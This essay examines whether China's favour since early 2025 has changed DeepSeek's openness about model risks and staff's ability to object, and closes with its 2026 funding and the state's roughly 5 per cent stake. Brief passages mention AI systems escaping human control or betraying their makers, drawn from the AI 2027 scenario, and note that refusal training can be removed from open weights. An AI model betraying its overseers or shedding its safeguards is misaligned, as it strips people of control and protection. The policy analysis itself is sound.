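# DeepSeek's safety practice since China made it a national champion

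## DeepSeek and its embrace by the Chinese state in early 2025

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company based in Hangzhou, China. It builds large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and lets anyone download them. Liang Wenfeng, an engineer who had made his money in hedge funds, founded the company in July 2023 and still runs it. In January 2025 it released R1, which performed about as well as o1, then the leading reasoning model of the American company OpenAI. Within a month, Liang had attended meetings with China's premier and its president. Commentators began calling DeepSeek a national champion, meaning a company that a state favours and protects as a source of national strength. It matters outside China whether the state's support has changed how openly DeepSeek discusses the dangers of its models, and whether people inside the lab can raise concerns about them, because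 the models run on computers all over the world and nobody can recall them.

### The hedge fund behind the lab

Liang grew up in a small city in Guangdong, the son of a primary school teacher, and studied AI at Zhejiang University. In 2015 he co-founded High-Flyer, a quantitative fund, which trades using mathematical models. By 2021 it managed about 100 billion yuan and had bought far more computing power than trading required. Yu (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, put the cost of its first cluster, with 1,100 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used to train AI models), at about 200 million yuan. The second cost 1 billion yuan and held about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which people in the industry considered the minimum for training a large model from scratch. High-Flyer had them before the United States restricted sales of such chips to China in October 2022.

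DeepSeek started out needing neither outside investors nor the state. Liang told Yu that venture capitalists wanted a quick exit and had little patience for research, and that High-Flyer's own research budget would fund the lab. In a second interview, from July 2024, he said that money had never been a problem for the lab, but the chip bans were. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of that interview, highlighted the company's mission statement, which did not mention safety, only "unraveling the mystery of AGI with curiosity". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can.) The omission predates any meeting with a Chinese leader, so state favour cannot explain it.

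DeepSeek released R1 for free on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in long written steps before answering. OpenAI had released the full version of its own reasoning model, o1, only the month before. DeepSeek said that training V3, the model underlying R1, had cost about $5.5 million. That figure covered only the final training run, not the research or hardware behind it, and the newsletter Geopolitechs called it "merely the tip of the iceberg". Even so, R1 undermined the common beliefs that American export controls had left Chinese labs well behind and that building a frontier model required enormous spending. By 27 January DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia's shares fell by more than a sixth that day. Chinese leaders seem to have been surprised too. According to *China's AI Policy at the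 Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), ChatGPT had persuaded Beijing in late 2022 that it was behind, and R1 restored its confidence.

### Three public occasions

On the day of the release, Liang went to Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, for a symposium with Premier Li Qiang. The premier holds one each January to gather opinions on the draft Government Work Report, the policy statement he delivers in March. Liang was one of nine speakers and the only one from a company that makes language models. The others included a banker, a hospital's deputy director, a specialist in ancient books and an Olympic gymnast. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* interpreted the invitation as political recognition of DeepSeek's place in Chinese AI.

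That reading is fair, but the timing complicates the usual story, in which R1 stunned the world and the state then came running. The market panic was still a week away, and officials hardly fill such a seat on the morning of the meeting. They must have picked Liang on the strength of earlier work, perhaps V3 or the price war that DeepSeek had set off among Chinese developers in 2024. Nor was the seat new. Robin Li of the search company Baidu had attended the year before. In January 2026 it was the turn of Yan Junjie, who heads the AI firm MiniMax, as Zhang, in *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, reported. (Zhang counted Yan as only the second guest from an AI company, after Liang, which overlooks Baidu.)

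The larger occasion came on 17 February, when Xi Jinping met private entrepreneurs, with DeepSeek among the companies represented. DeepSeek had also helped to improve the mood. China Policy's *Xi chairs symposium on private enterprise* explained that business confidence had not recovered from the 2021 crackdowns on technology and private tutoring companies, but Chinese shares in Hong Kong had been rallying since DeepSeek's rise. Xi wanted to build on the good news. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, counted 31 invited entrepreneurs, who came from semiconductors, batteries, robotics and cybersecurity, as well as dairy and pig farming.

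Liang did not speak at the meeting. The six who did came from the telecoms company Huawei, the carmaker BYD, the farming group New Hope, Will Semiconductor, the robot maker Unitree and the phone maker Xiaomi. Based on television footage, Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders* placed Liang in the front row, along with Jack Ma of Alibaba, Pony Ma of Tencent and the head of a dairy company. The official English account from the state news agency Xinhua, *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025), named the six speakers but did not mention DeepSeek. A social media account belonging to the state broadcaster confirmed that Liang had attended, the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported.

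Investors still studied the guest list. Caixin Global's *Xi Emphasizes Private Sector’s Role in Rare Meeting With Business Titans* (2025) linked a one-day fall in Baidu's shares to Robin Li's absence. RIETI went further and took Liang's attendance as proof that the government had made AI a core part of national strategy. The attendance of one guest out of 31 is weak evidence for that, though five of the six speakers did come from what RIETI calls hard technology. Xi asked the guests in general terms to be patriotic, obey the law and focus on their own business. Neither the Chinese nor the English account of the meeting mentions AI safety.

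Open praise followed on 4 March, when Lou Qinjian, spokesman for the annual session of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, answered a question about foreign unease over Chinese AI. He called the achievement of DeepSeek's young team "commendable", in The Standard's translation. Global Times' *DeepSeek's progress shows China tech's inclusiveness* (2025) reports that he credited DeepSeek's open-source approach with spreading AI around the world and contributing "Chinese wisdom" to it. He also said that AI brings unpredictable risks in security, governance and ethics, and that the government cares about preventing them, but he did not connect those risks to DeepSeek. Giving the models away, which he singled out for praise, is the choice with the largest consequences for safety. If DeepSeek ever wanted to withhold a model as too dangerous, it would be moving away from a practice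 that an official spokesman had praised.

### What "national champion" does and does not mean

Observers have called DeepSeek a "national champion", but no Chinese statute confers that title on an AI lab, and no official used it on any of these three occasions. ChinaTalk and Lawfare both inferred the status from signals. ChinaTalk put the phrase in quotation marks. Lawfare called DeepSeek a champion of China's technological ambitions, largely because of the meeting with Li Qiang, which it misdated by a year.

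The forms of recognition that carry legal weight were modest. Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next ‘DeepSeek Event’* lists two from before R1. A High-Flyer affiliate was a national "high-tech enterprise", a status that brings tax relief and that hundreds of thousands of Chinese firms share. DeepSeek's Beijing arm was one of thirty main drafters of a data security standards plan in 2023. These show that the company had an ordinary working relationship with the authorities. Atlantic Council's *Is DeepSeek a proof of concept?* said that DeepSeek, unlike Huawei and BYD, had not received extensive direct benefits from the government, though it had gained from the wider system of support for advanced technology.

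The company register that Exovera (2025) reproduced listed no state body as a direct shareholder of DeepSeek. Liang personally held 1%, and a partnership in Ningbo, one of his own holding vehicles, held the other 99%. Talks with a state fund about an investment came only in 2026. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued in The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* that it was "naive" to see the investment simply as support for a national champion. She saw it as a way to tie DeepSeek's products to Chinese chips.

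An invitation from Xi has softer, less visible effects than a shareholding or regulatory authority, since it gives nobody the power to vote on a company's decisions or order changes to its service. ChinaTalk expected DeepSeek to get easier access to money and contracts, along with more scrutiny and perhaps a "golden share", a small state stake with special rights. Singer and Sheehan thought that Chinese labs, which had been largely free to set their own policies on the most serious risks, might now hesitate to depart from the party's unspoken preferences. By mid-2025, the press had also reported limits on staff travel. However, Trivium China (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's main constraint was computing power, which depended on how many advanced chips China could make, and that socializing with local officials would not fix this.

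### Open weights, and why a lab can be open and silent at once

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. OpenAI keeps the weights of its leading models on its own servers and sells access to the models. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, which makes them "open-weight" models that anyone can download and run. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* treats openness as a matter of degree, and DeepSeek is partly open because it releases weights and detailed technical papers under a permissive licence, but not its training data.

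Publishing a model's weights changes which safety measures still work. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and the downloaded weights include that training, but a user with modest skill and equipment can train the refusals away. Guardrails are filters that a provider runs around a model on its own service, such as a second program that reads questions and answers and blocks some of them. They are not included in the weights, so someone who runs R1 on a private machine has no DeepSeek filter in the way. DeepSeek also cannot see what that person does or withdraw the model.

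What a lab learns about a model and tells others before releasing it is therefore important. Labs usually share this in a model card, a short document that describes the model, how the developer tested it and its known limits. Other organizations can check the developer's claims by testing the model themselves, which is called third-party evaluation. Open weights make this easy because a university or government institute can download the model and test it without asking permission, but by then everyone else can download it too. A lab can be among the most open in the world about its engineering and still publish nothing about what its models could help someone do. People who praise DeepSeek's "openness" tend to conflate these two kinds of disclosure.

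### Content safety and systemic risk

"AI safety" has a similar double meaning in China. It can refer to content safety, which means keeping a model's output within legal and political limits. An example would be DeepSeek's chatbot declining to say what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989. The term can also refer to protection against systemic risk, which many writers call frontier risk. This is the risk of large-scale harm from advanced AI, including cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of human control over AI systems. It also includes the risk that someone with little training in biology might download a model, strip out its refusals and have it guide them towards a dangerous pathogen.

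Chinese regulators have detailed rules for content safety. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a standard that requires developers to guard against 31 listed risks and keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least once a month. Some of the 31 risks match international practice, but the regime's political security takes priority. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, sends teams to audit companies, and Singer and Sheehan found that these teams focus on how models answer politically sensitive questions. A lab could pass every such test without checking whether its model can help someone write malware or make a weapon.

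Chinese officials do pay attention to systemic risk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that one of the country's top seven officials warned against unrestrained AI competition at Davos, in the same weeks as the R1 shock. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released later in 2025, gave more space to catastrophic risks and the particular risks of open-source models. The framework is guidance, however, and for a lab in DeepSeek's position in early 2025, the requirements backed by inspections concerned content.

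### What a change would look like

The baseline is DeepSeek before January 2025, when it published long technical papers and had a mission statement that did not mention safety. More openness about risk would appear in public documents. A model card might report results from tests of cyberattack or biological skills, with enough detail for others to repeat them. DeepSeek might also publish a threshold above which it would withhold a model's weights, or let outsiders test a model before release. Less openness would mean that DeepSeek stopped publishing things it used to publish, whether papers, test results or weights. No change would count equally against the view that state favour makes a lab more guarded and the view that it makes a lab more responsible.

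DeepSeek's publications may not reflect all of its safety work. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, posted on the forum LessWrong, relays an anonymous claim that DeepSeek tests its models for dangerous capabilities before release but does not mention it. The writer put the chance that any such tests were state of the art at less than one in five. Outsiders cannot verify whether the tests exist or how good they are, so they can assess only what DeepSeek discloses.

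It is even harder to observe how much weight concerns raised inside DeepSeek carry. In the 2024 interview Liang described a lab without hierarchy, where anyone who sees a problem discusses it with a colleague and anyone can use the training cluster without approval. A year earlier he had told Yu that High-Flyer had no written corporate culture because written rules get in the way of innovation. A researcher worried about a model could presumably tell Liang directly, but on this account nobody had to respond, and nobody below Liang had a recognised power to stop a release. Signs of a stronger position for researchers would be a named person or committee who can delay a launch, a way to object without going through one's own manager, protection for those who use it, or a known case in which an objection changed what DeepSeek released. Signs of a weaker position would be researchers resigning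 without explanation, or needing permission to travel, speak in public or leave.

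## Three views of what state backing does to a lab's safety practice

Observers expect to find different signs at DeepSeek depending on what they think state backing does to a lab. Some writers think it makes a lab less open, so that it publishes less, lets in fewer outsiders and gives its researchers less room to object. Others think it makes a lab more careful, because China's leaders want AI they can control and a company that carries national prestige cannot risk a disaster. State backing may also matter little, and DeepSeek's safety practice may follow instead from its size, its distance from the frontier and its belief in sharing models.

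Few of the people who developed these ideas had DeepSeek in mind. The most detailed arguments about closure concern an American project that does not exist yet, and those about discipline concern Chinese policy in general. Applying them to DeepSeek takes extra steps of reasoning, which tend to be the weakest.

### Backing closes a lab

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued against a growing push in Washington for the American government to lead a race to superintelligence (AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks). They accepted its supporters' premise that the first state to build such a system would gain a decisive military advantage, and tried to show that this premise makes racing extremely dangerous. They worried that a government that fears losing has a reason to move resources from research on controlling AI to making it more capable, and has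 to work quickly and in secret, without public input.

Their worked example shows that this can happen without anyone being careless. Suppose a state sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that its rival will build one if the state holds back. If the state considers these outcomes equally bad and cares only about its own survival, it goes ahead. A lab working for such a state could report the 10 per cent risk honestly and still be told to keep the launch date.

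Katzke and Futerman also draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain why arms control treaties are rare. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but whatever they reveal may also help an enemy. Model cards raise a similar problem, because publishing detailed results of cyberattack tests warns the public about a model but also shows foreign intelligence services what it can do. An official who regards the lab as a strategic asset has reason to treat such results as a leak.

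The most detailed account of how secrecy would damage safety work comes from Kokotajlo (2025), in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, was writing about American labs and the White House. He expects events to run roughly like this:

1. A lab's leaders keep their most capable system secret for months, because they fear a public backlash and do not want competitors or politicians to interfere.
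2. Only a few dozen people are then in a position to judge whether the system is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials decides which of their warnings to take seriously.
3. The government hesitates to consult outside experts, since each of them might leak.
4. The president already knows the secret and has agreed to protect it, so an employee who goes public looks like a traitor.
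5. The small group convinces itself that the system is safe, and hardly anyone remains who could correct it.

State backing does the most damage when an employee wants to speak up about a lab's problems. A government that has praised and protected the lab would share in the embarrassment, so it may be less glad to hear from a whistleblower than a government that simply didn't know about the problems.

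*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) turns this reasoning into a story with a Chinese lab in it. China's leader starts to nationalise the country's AI research in mid-2026, and the best researchers gradually join a collective under DeepCent, a fictional stand-in for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others. They are to live and work in a guarded zone beside a nuclear power plant. The government cuts the zone off from outside networks and divides it into sealed compartments. The story describes the effect of security on safety staff at DeepCent's American rival, not at DeepCent. A defence contract requires security clearances there within two months, and people sympathetic to AI safety lose their jobs or their influence because managers fear that they might blow the whistle. The rival had also promised to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment,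 but it gets round this by counting only public releases as deployment.

The Chinese half of the scenario has not come true so far. In December 2026, months after the fictional nationalisation begins, DeepSeek reaffirmed its commitment to publishing weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026). The scenario was always presented as one possible future among many, but anyone who cites DeepCent as a portrait of DeepSeek has to account for this difference.

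Singer and Sheehan, who write on Chinese politics, describe a cycle in which China's leaders loosen control of technology companies when they feel behind and tighten it when they feel strong. In April 2023, for example, the internet regulator drafted rules requiring all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, a standard no developer could have met. Scholars and companies objected, and with China trailing the United States, the regulator issued a milder final version in July. After DeepSeek released R1, China's leaders no longer felt behind. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, were screening investors before they could meet the company's managers. Some employees had reportedly surrendered their passports because they had access to information that might count as state secrets.

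If those reports are right, the most important step in the argument has already begun. A company can publish its own trade secrets but not state secrets, and an employee who mentions a state secret risks prosecution. However, the reports, as Singer and Sheehan relay them, concern sensitive information in general, not the results of safety tests. Singer and Sheehan also did not consider a new crackdown certain. In earlier cycles, technological confidence and economic growth had moved together. In 2025 the AI labs were strong but the economy was weak, which gave the leadership a reason to go easy on the labs.

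Johnson (2025) went further in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. He described pursuing AGI as a top priority of the Communist Party, and expected success to bind the resulting models to the party-state, including in how developers align them (train them to behave as intended). If he is right, a lab could not decide for itself what counts as a well-behaved model. He featured a Beijing institute that the city government and the science ministry had backed from its founding in 2020. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, so its future may look different.

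There is also a little evidence on whether bad news about Chinese AI is a sensitive subject. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (2025) examined what Chinese outlets published in the first four days after the scenario appeared. Many left out China, DeepCent and the race with America, and others softened or removed the passages about espionage and AI systems betraying their makers. That fits with editors avoiding embarrassment to the state. But the scenario also has Chinese spies stealing an American model, which would make any Chinese editor cautious. Editors also work under different rules from engineers.

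The argument is weakest where it assumes that a backed lab hides its best work, because DeepSeek gives its models away. Kokotajlo recommends that labs tell the public what their systems can do, publish their reasons for thinking those systems safe and let employees criticise those reasons freely, while keeping the weights away from terrorists. In early 2025 DeepSeek did nearly the reverse, releasing the weights with little public discussion of the models' dangers. As long as it keeps releasing weights, no official can hide what a released model can do. Secrecy could then affect only what the weights do not reveal, such as unreleased models, internal test results and staff opinions.

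The state could end the releases. In *Dario Amodei + DeepSeek's New Burdens*, a pseudonymous article from early 2025 that describes itself as speculative, Smith suggested that the party might insist on this once the technology reached a certain level. Such an order would be hard to interpret, because keeping a powerful model's weights private is both the most obvious form of closure and what many safety researchers would recommend.

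### Backing disciplines a lab

On 25 April 2025, three months after R1's release, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's two dozen or so most senior officials, that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges". He was speaking at a collective study session, which the Politburo holds about every six weeks on a single subject. Only one earlier session, in October 2018, had been about AI. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi called for faster work on laws and ethical rules. He also wanted systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies, to "ensure the safety, reliability, and controllability of AI".

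People who believe the state is pushing labs towards caution rely heavily on this session, with some reason. Governments prepare early warning and emergency response for accidents and attacks, and would have little use for them in stopping a chatbot from mentioning Tiananmen Square.

Only one of the six paragraphs that Xinhua gave to Xi's remarks after the lecture deals with risk, though. The others cover winning superiority in AI, mastering high-end chips, applying AI in industry, financing it and spreading it to poorer countries. The word "controllable" also appears in two senses, which can mislead English readers. Xi wanted AI itself to be controllable, but he also wanted an "autonomously controllable" system of hardware and software, meaning one that foreign governments cannot cut off. MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* treats "independent and controllable"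 AI as a response to American export controls. A count of how often Chinese leaders demand controllable AI would therefore mix safety policy with industrial policy.

Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, has made the best-known case that the leadership means what it says about risk. His 2025 Time article, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, answered Americans who wanted to drop safety rules on the grounds that China had none. He quoted Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who said at Davos that January that a driver needs working brakes before stepping on the accelerator. Tse takes this to mean that Chinese leaders regard safety as a condition of going fast. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, adds Ding's warning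 that reckless competition among countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. The memo's July 2026 edition cites a speech that Xi gave in Shanghai that month on global AI governance, so the leadership's interest continued after Ding's speech.

Both Tse and MIRI want Washington and Beijing to cooperate, which gives them a reason to collect encouraging quotations. Tse also noted that China's national emergency plan now lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks, and that regulators had removed more than 3,500 AI products from the market for breaking the rules. The emergency plan is relevant to systemic risk, but the removals are weaker evidence because a product can break Chinese rules without posing that kind of risk.

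Chinese scientists worried about advanced AI before the country's leaders spoke of it. The Carnegie Endowment traced the concern among elite researchers to about 2020. In 2021 Gao Wen, who directs a large AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper about the risks of AGI and how to control it. In February 2025 some of these experts gained an organization, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as the counterpart of the British and American safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment called it a "significant victory" for people who had long warned of catastrophe, but noted that its influence inside China was untested. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* was more skeptical, reporting that the association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese, although an official of the state planning commission had confirmed that the government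 backed it.

According to this argument, scientists persuade the leadership that AI could get out of hand. The leadership then calls for control, and ministries and standards bodies turn that call into expectations for companies. Every Chinese developer faces those expectations, but a national champion has more to lose by ignoring them. Any lab would be in trouble if terrorists used its model, but if the model were DeepSeek's, the officials who had praised the company would be in trouble too. DeepSeek's managers know this, so they spend more on testing, limit what they release and listen when a researcher reports a problem.

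Like the argument about closure, this one starts from a lab's fear of embarrassing its patron, but it reaches the opposite conclusion. Whether the lab fixes faults or hides them depends partly on whether anyone else can find them. A lab can easily hide a fault when only it can examine the model. With open weights, a university in another country may find the fault within a week. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University makes a related argument in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. When third parties can repeat a safety test, Dong says, safety spending becomes an investment with demonstrable value instead of a compliance cost of doubtful value. On this reasoning, DeepSeek's open weights should push it to fix faults, at least those that outsiders know how to test for.

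The argument is most likely to fail at the step from the leadership's general wishes to a particular lab's test plan. Xi did not ask anyone to check whether a model can help make a pathogen, and a company eager to please could have followed only the content rules that inspectors enforced. Singer and Sheehan expected deference to unspoken party norms, but this would make a lab safer only if those norms called for caution, and it could equally lead the lab to keep quiet.

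The state might also impose discipline by order, whether or not the lab is prudent. In an early 2025 article on the future of Chinese open-source AI, ChinaTalk noted that China does not let civilians buy guns, and doubted that the party would let a model circulate freely once one person could use it to black out a city. A lab that expects such an order has an incentive to set its own limits first, so its safety policy might reflect the state's wishes even if no official had asked for one.

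State backing could make a lab more disciplined about safety without making it more open. The lab could run thorough tests, give the results to a ministry and publish none of them. Foreign observers would then see no published results, as they would expect from a lab that had stopped caring about safety.

### Backing matters little

The view that state support makes little difference has to rely on writers who were mostly explaining why DeepSeek was so good. ChinaTalk told readers to take the company's statements of principle at face value, because "this isn't a government front". It said DeepSeek had no plan for near-term profit and operated in the opposite way to traditional state-backed industry. Liang described a lab without hierarchy, and ChinaTalk added that it had no performance targets or competing teams, comparing it to a happy group of academics.

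A small lab can produce excellent research and still lack a safety department, because it has few departments of any kind. If it is also short of chips, its staff will put their effort into the next model. It may therefore not carry out a biological risk assessment even if the government in Beijing has not forbidden one.

Engineers' beliefs about sharing also favor releasing model weights. Kevin Xu, who writes the technology newsletter Interconnected, told ChinaTalk's readers that most Chinese engineers are thrilled when a Silicon Valley company uses their open-source code. They know that foreigners assume Chinese technology is copied, and they want to make something good enough for others to use. An engineer who feels this way sees releasing the weights as the reward for the work and a committee looking for reasons to withhold them as a nuisance. Xu detected some nationalism in this attitude,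 but it is the engineers' own and doesn't depend on instructions from the party.

DeepSeek was also catching up with other labs. Stanford HAI described the American chip restrictions and the release of ChatGPT, a month apart in late 2022, as a double shock to Chinese developers. A lab that is behind can tell itself that any danger in its model already exists in someone else's, but this is reasonable only if the stronger models can already be downloaded. A weaker model then gives a criminal little that is new. If the stronger model is closed, matching its abilities in a model without guardrails adds to the risk. Under its December 2026 policy, DeepSeek accounts for this difference by comparing each new model with both the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, ChinaTechNews reported.

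If these were the reasons for DeepSeek's thin early safety work, that work should improve when they change. As its models approach the frontier, DeepSeek can no longer use being behind as an excuse. Foreign laws and business customers may demand documents not previously required. Rivals also set an example. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, discussed DeepSeek's AI risk management policy alongside what American companies had done in the preceding weeks. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of an internal model to meet its safety standards. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive proposed a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and Anthropic had put off training its next model until January. DeepSeek published its policy on 3 December. The timing suggests a response to its rivals, but a policy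 that sets up a committee and several levels of review probably took longer than two weeks to write.

Older Chinese champions offer some support for the idea that a company's own character matters more than its patron. Smith compared two of them, drawing on the work of the scholar Douglas Fuller. After the computer maker Lenovo won a large state tender in 1996, the state's share of its sales rose from 21 to 31 per cent and it became less inventive. Huawei also had powerful friends, but it declined offers of further loans because its founder feared nationalisation. In 2002 it committed to a mobile phone technology that the state kept delaying, and spent 6 billion yuan on it. Both cases are about innovation, and a company that protects its research budget from officials may not protect its safety researchers. Still, they are evidence against the idea that state backing affects every company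 in the same way.

The causes this view cites are not independent of the state. One is stronger models, which need chips, and MERICS found that Beijing reserves its heaviest support for the chip industry. A lab that relies on Chinese chips therefore depends on the state indirectly, even if that focus means the state leaves model developers alone. If state-supported chips help DeepSeek reach the frontier, and reaching the frontier leads it to write a safety policy, then state backing is part of the cause. The belief in open-weight models may also depend on the state, because nobody has seen it survive official disapproval. ChinaTalk, which vouched for the sincerity of DeepSeek's engineers, warned that governments might want to take control as models became more powerful.

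A theory that attributes changes in DeepSeek's safety practice to stronger models, rivals, customers and foreign law can explain almost any change after the fact. It is worth testing only if it predicts when practice will change and how other labs will compare. DeepSeek's practice should change when one of those causes changes, and other Chinese labs in the same technical position should change at about the same time, whether or not their founders have met Xi.

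### What to look for

State backing could make one part of a lab more secretive and another more disciplined. DeepSeek might test its models more thoroughly while its researchers lose the freedom to discuss the results, and both accounts would then be partly right. It is therefore unwise to rely on one kind of evidence. Disclosure is the easiest to observe, but a disciplined lab may report only to officials. What staff can say, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice", is better for telling the two accounts apart. Timing also helps, because the dates of speeches, laws and model releases are public.

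| | If backing closes a lab | If backing disciplines a lab | If backing matters little |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure** | Model cards and papers contain less about dangerous abilities, even while the weights stay public | DeepSeek sets limits and tests against them, then publishes the results or gives them to officials | Disclosure grows as models near the frontier and resembles what rivals publish |
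| **Outside testing** | Outsiders get no early access and can test only released weights | Chinese institutes test models before release; foreign ones may have to wait | Outsiders test what they can download, and get early access only if customers or foreign law require it |
| **Model behaviour** | Models become stricter about politics, while resistance to dangerous requests lags behind their abilities | Resistance to dangerous requests and to jailbreaks improves with successive releases | Behaviour follows training methods and resembles that of other open-weight labs |
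| **Staff speech** | Researchers need permission to travel or speak, and criticism looks disloyal | Someone inside gains the power to delay a release, though staff may speak no more freely in public | Researchers raise concerns informally with Liang until the lab grows too large for that |
| **Timing of change** | Soon after the meetings of early 2025, as official attention increases | After the April 2025 Politburo session and the rules that follow it | When a stronger model, a foreign legal deadline or a rival's move arrives, and at other Chinese labs too |

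## How much control the state has over DeepSeek

When Liang met Xi in February 2025, no state body was a direct shareholder of DeepSeek. By the end of 2026, state-owned companies and a national fund had reportedly invested about 30 billion yuan in it, two ministries had proposed export controls on the most powerful AI models, and the internet regulator had reportedly questioned DeepSeek's staff. State control affects safety through what DeepSeek tests, what it publishes about the results and whether it releases a model's weights. Some forms of state influence affect those decisions much more directly than others, and the evidence for them ranges from published law to unnamed sources.

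### Who could invest

Zhejiang officials vetted would-be investors in DeepSeek in 2025, according to press reports relayed by Singer and Sheehan. This was the first reported means of state control over the company, and the claim is not based on any published rule. The vetting had little effect on DeepSeek at the time because Liang was not looking for investors.

Such vetting affects who owns a stake, and so who might later press for faster releases or better documentation, but it gives officials no say over a particular model. Beijing's interest in ownership grew in 2026, after Meta bought the AI company Manus for $2 billion and the Chinese government made Meta undo the deal. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that Beijing then moved to limit American investment in companies with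 sensitive technology. The press has not named any foreign technology company among DeepSeek's investors.

### Two funding rounds in 2026

DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in June 2026. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) cites a source who said the company raised about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 400 billion. Liang was the largest backer, putting in about 20 billion yuan of his own money, although people following the deal had expected the state's semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, to lead the round. A month earlier, he had told investors in an online meeting that DeepSeek wanted only to do what would make its models more intelligent. He was probably warning off anyone who hoped for quick products, but the remark also leaves no obvious place for safety research.

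Investors had to put their money into an entity that Liang holds, give up their voting rights and keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. The American publication The Information reported these unusual terms, which the Chinese site Zhidx (智东西) summarised in *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). The terms deny investors the two usual ways shareholders put pressure on a company, voting and selling. Only the national AI fund, which invested 1 billion yuan, was exempt.

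Reporters have not explained what the fund gained from its exemption from Liang's terms. It presumably holds its shares directly and can vote them. Direct shareholders in a Chinese limited company also have a legal right to see board resolutions and accounts, so the fund may be more useful to the state for its access to information than for its vote. The exemption gives the state less control than the "golden share" that ChinaTalk expected in 2025, unless the fund also obtained an unreported veto.

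In a second round in October, DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors, led by the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to details of the deal obtained by The Information (*Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*). It doubled its target partway through, mainly because of chip prices. Over the four months of fundraising, the price of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries. DeepSeek also wanted a reserve in case the AI boom collapsed.

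State-owned investors supplied about 27 per cent of this money, compared with 2 per cent in June. The national AI fund put in another 1 billion yuan. The rest of the increase came from companies such as China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and the investment banks CICC and Citic Securities, which each invested 2 billion to 8 billion yuan.

DeepSeek has not published any of these figures, but company records support some of them. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, the second-round investors hold their stake through the partnership Hangzhou Chengyan, which owns 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek. Tencent's affiliates and three funds backed by CATL each supplied about 9.6 per cent of the money, or roughly 10 billion yuan. China Mobile and a Citic Securities entity each supplied about 7.7 per cent, or roughly 8 billion. The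 Information had reported almost the same amounts three weeks earlier, so its figure of 27 per cent deserves some trust.

### What the state's money buys

The state supplied about 19 per cent of the money raised across both rounds, or about 29.5 billion of 155.5 billion yuan. That was 1 billion of the 50 billion yuan raised in one round (2 per cent) and about 28.5 billion of the 105.5 billion raised in the other (27 per cent). Its stake in DeepSeek is smaller than 19 per cent because investors bought only part of the company. Liang's vehicles owned all of it before the rounds and kept most of it.

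| | First round | Second round | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised (billion yuan) | 50 | 105.5 | 155.5 |
| State's share of the money | 2% | 27% | 19% |
| State's money (billion yuan) | 1 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| Part of DeepSeek that the round bought | 12.5% | 17.3% | |
| State's part of DeepSeek after October | 0.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |

State investors own about 5 per cent of DeepSeek, assuming that everyone in a round paid the same price. In June, investors paid 50 billion yuan for an eighth of the company, which was then worth 400 billion. The state's share of that eighth was 2 per cent, or 0.25 per cent of DeepSeek, which the October round diluted to about 0.2 per cent. Investors in the October round bought 17.3 per cent of the company, and the state's share of that was 27 per cent, or 4.7 per cent of DeepSeek.

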